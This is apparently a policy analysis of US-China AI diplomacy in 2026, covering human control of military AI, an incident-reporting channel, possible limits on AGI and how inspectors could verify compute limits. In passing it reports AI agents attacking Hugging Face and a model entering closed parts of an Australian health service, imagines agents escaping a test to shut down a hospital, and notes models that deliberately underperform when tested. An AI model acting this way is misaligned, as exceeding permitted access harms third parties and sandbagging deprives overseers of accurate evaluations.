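Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

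China's account is much more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The quoted phrase comes from his 2023 initiative, and Xinhua attributes the statement to Xi alone rather than to both leaders. The report does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel.

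Xi may well have agreed with Trump about military decisions when they spoke. But in 2024 Beijing published its commitment on nuclear weapons in almost the same words as Washington, so it is willing to publish such a commitment once diplomats have agreed on the text. The lack of a written statement this time suggests that they had not agreed on one. Bessent may also have overstated a general remark about human control.

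Even as Bessent describes it, the understanding leaves most of the difficult questions open. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval is enough, the targeting software that two PLA officers described in 2025 could still carry out an attack by itself. American plans may depend on the answer too. On 30 September, Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

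In Shenzhen, the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in their relations. The plan could eventually cover AI. Beijing avoided openly breaking with Washington over its new chip rule. On 24 November, Beijing extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

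### What the incident channel lacks

Suppose that AI agents escape from a test at a Chinese company and shut down an American hospital's computers. For the channel to help, the company must notice the escape and tell Beijing. An official there must judge the incident serious enough to report and know whom to contact in Washington. The person who receives the message must then believe it. So far the two governments have not said how any of these steps would work.

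Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. Both countries have some partial rules. California passed a law in 2025 that makes large developers report critical safety incidents to a state office. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours since November 2025, but this rule is meant mainly for operators whose own systems are under attack. A laboratory may also be slow to learn what its agents have done. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

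The two governments have not published a threshold for reporting either, and experts propose different ones. Triolo suggests that an autonomous agent's unauthorized access to a website or other internet resource in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, as in the hospital example. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government health-statistics service that were closed to the public, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. A similar incident in China would probably meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold would produce many messages and reveal weaknesses in each country's laboratories, while a high one might delay the first message until the middle of a crisis.

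It is also unclear who would send or answer the messages. Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated the channel, but both are responsible mainly for economic policy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a single institution with the ability to test models, authority over national security, and access to top leaders. Triolo thinks the channel would need its own technical staff. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons.

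Even a prompt warning might not convince the other side. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Tsinghua University's CISS has given a similar warning about cyber incidents. A government could also mistake an attack for an accident if the side that ordered it used the channel to blame a runaway AI.

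China's use of earlier hotlines is discouraging. According to War on the Rocks, the two countries announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and agreed on another between their defence ministries in 2008. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have often compared such hotlines to seat belts for a speeding driver, because they think the hotlines make it safer for American forces to operate near China. This objection applies less to AI, because an accident in a Chinese laboratory has nothing to do with American patrols. Beijing might welcome a way to explain such an accident to Washington.

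Regular use would make the channel more likely to work. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum with regular meetings and a narrow agenda, drawing on the two militaries' maritime safety talks. Those talks began in 1998, but Beijing suspended them in 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, and resumed them only in 2024. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes routine exchanges of technical information between emergencies. It would keep the channel voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. Beijing would find that easy to accept, but it could stop answering at any time without breaking a promise.

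### Would Beijing accept a binding limit on AGI?

Beijing would give up less by accepting a binding limit than would a government whose AI strategy depended entirely on AGI. Most of what China's leaders want from AI does not require AGI, so a limit on the most capable models would leave most of the AI+ initiative unaffected. It would also spare the Party the problems that AGI could cause for censorship and jobs. Xi called for permanent human control of AI in July 2026, and a limit on AGI would be one way to secure it.

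It is less clear whether a country that is behind should want a freeze, which would stop the leader from pulling away but also keep the follower from catching up. If Beijing expects the American lead to stay at a few months, a freeze would mainly keep China behind. If it expects self-improving American systems to multiply that lead, a freeze could save it from permanent defeat. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief makes a freeze unattractive. Beijing would therefore become more interested in a freeze if it came to believe that AGI was near and decisive, but by then Washington might be unwilling to stop because it was so close to winning.

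A ceiling above the current frontier would suit China better than a freeze. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, 25 times as many as the largest Chinese models released by October 2026. Under a ceiling of 10^27 operations, Chinese companies could train a model with 50 times as much computing power as they had used before, while xAI could only double its own. For the same reason, American negotiators would be reluctant to offer one.

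Chip controls are a more immediate obstacle. They already limit what Chinese laboratories can train, so under a treaty China would have to accept a second limit while Washington kept sole control of the first. The US Commerce Department published its rule on overseas data centres three days before the Shenzhen summit, and China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders. Beijing would almost certainly demand looser chip controls in return for a limit on training, but Washington excluded those controls from the September talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also recommends keeping export controls out of the safety dialogue. That makes sense if the goal is to share technical advice, but excluding them would be much harder if the two sides were negotiating limits on what each can build.

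Washington has not offered a binding limit either. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" that did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. These remarks are compatible if he meant light rules that each country would apply for itself. As long as Trump rejects binding international rules, Beijing can call for global governance without saying what it would give up.

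### What nuclear arms control suggests

China faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons, when it had far fewer than its rival. It called the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere a fraud. It refused to join because it had not yet tested a bomb and the treaty would have made testing harder. It tested its first bomb in 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized China as one of five nuclear powers, but Beijing rejected it for more than two decades and joined only in 1992.

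China's decision to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is more encouraging. It carried out its last test in July 1996 and signed the treaty that September, though neither China nor the United States has ratified it. China had tested only 45 times, whereas the United States had tested more than 1,000 times and had far more data for designing warheads. So China agreed to a limit that preserved an American advantage, once it had the warheads it thought it needed. Beijing may similarly accept a limit on AI that leaves it behind if it thinks second place is good enough. This is much less likely if it believes a lead in AGI would be decisive.

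China has refused to limit how many warheads it has. When the first Trump administration invited it to join talks with Russia, a senior Chinese diplomat said in July 2020 that China would gladly take part if the United States first came down to China's level. American officials estimated China's stockpile at a little over 200 warheads that year and at more than 600 by 2024, when the United States still had about 3,700. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026) reports that China, Russia and the United States were all modernizing their arsenals in 2026. Beijing's view of what is enough can therefore change, and it might consider a limit it accepted in 2027 inadequate by 2035.

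Beijing has also used arms-control talks as leverage. It held one round with the Biden administration in November 2023 and suspended the talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Bessent says Trump and Xi discussed nuclear weapons again in Shenzhen, so Beijing's position may be shifting.

China has accepted international inspection in some cases. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since let international inspectors into its chemical plants. The convention bans the weapons for all members, and every member with relevant factories is subject to inspection. During the nuclear test ban negotiations, however, China resisted making it easy for one country to demand an inspection of another. Under the final treaty, 30 of the 51 members of the executive council must approve an inspection. Beijing also stopped publishing its voluntary annual figures on civilian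 plutonium after the 2016 figures, which is a bad sign for a voluntary channel on AI incidents.

This record suggests that Beijing would reject a freeze at today's levels, which would leave the United States with the better models. Beijing might consider a ban on systems that neither country has built yet, such as AI that develops its successors without human researchers. Such a ban would at least treat both countries alike, as the chemical weapons treaty does. But armies had come to see chemical weapons as not very useful, whereas both governments expect AI to make their countries richer and stronger.

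### What inspectors would have to measure

Inspectors checking a limit on AGI would have to monitor what it takes to build it, probably starting with chips, electricity and large training runs. They cannot measure how close a developer is to AGI by inspecting its data centres, and testing its models would be inconclusive because some models deliberately do worse when they detect a test.

Chips are the easiest of these to count, because only a few factories can make the best ones. But a small error in the count could hide a large project. The Institute for Progress has forecast that smuggled chips would supply about 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Suppose China had the equivalent of a million Nvidia H200 chips and inspectors missed 7% of them. The 70,000 uncounted chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six weeks.

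At one site, those chips would draw about 50 megawatts and be hard to hide from satellites. Spread over 70 sites, they would draw only 0.7 megawatts at each and be easy to hide in ordinary office parks or factories. Training across many sites is slower and more difficult, but a government determined to cheat might accept that. A data centre that runs a model for customers can also use as much power as one that trains a model, so electricity use alone does not show what the chips are doing.

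To tell the difference, inspectors would need records from the chips. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the snapshots matched. This could work without publishing the model, but both countries would have to trust the chips' built-in software and the people with access to the records.

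The limit would also have to fall over time. Epoch estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations today would need about an eighth as many in two years. A fixed limit would therefore permit increasingly capable systems, and lowering it would require new negotiations or a body with the power to do so.

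Washington would doubt China's figures because it cannot easily check how many chips Huawei makes or how many others Chinese companies have smuggled in. It would also worry that Chinese engineers could not safely report a violation that their own government had ordered. Beijing would have doubts about American military data centres and those that American companies run in allied countries. It might also regard inspectors as spies who could steal a model or identify targets for sabotage. It would find monitoring devices inside American chips especially hard to accept. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia because it was worried about features that could track a chip's location or shut it down remotely.

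### From the easiest agreement to the hardest

The possible agreements differ in how much each side would have to reveal and how much it would have to give up.

1. Regular talks and exchanges of testing methods are the easiest, because both governments have already agreed to a dialogue and either can choose what to share. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about risk is the "low-hanging fruit". Detailed test results would be harder to exchange, since they can reveal what a country's best models are able to do.

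2. Rules for the incident channel come next. The two governments would have to name contacts, agree on a threshold and make companies report incidents at home. None of this would slow either country's AI research, but each would sometimes have to admit embarrassing accidents to its main rival.

3. A written promise to keep humans in military decisions would be fairly easy to sign, at least if it left "major military operation" vague. Both governments have already made such a promise about nuclear weapons. But neither could check how quickly the other's officers approved a machine's recommendations. A promise not to sabotage each other's AI projects would have a similar weakness, because either side could deny a covert attack.

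4. Shared limits on releasing dangerous models would start to affect business. Both governments want to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, for example, but effective safeguards might require companies not to publish some models' weights. That would hurt Chinese companies that use open models to win foreign customers. Washington has also considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese open models, according to Quartz (2026), so Beijing could suspect it of seeking a commercial advantage. Brookings expects release restrictions to become possible only after smaller steps have built some trust.

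5. A ceiling on training runs, or a ban on AI that develops its successors without human researchers, would require inspections and probably a bargain over chips. Beijing would be more likely to accept a high ceiling that applied equally to both countries. Washington would have to give up some of the advantage that its larger supply of chips provides, and neither side would want the other's inspectors in its best laboratories.

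6. A freeze at today's level or a complete ban on AGI would be the hardest. A freeze would preserve the American lead, which makes it harder for Beijing to accept than a high ceiling. A ban would treat the two countries more equally, but they would have to agree on what AGI is, and China's own Five-Year Plan calls for exploring ways to develop it. Both governments would also have to believe that AGI was dangerous enough to give up, and that the other would not build it in secret.
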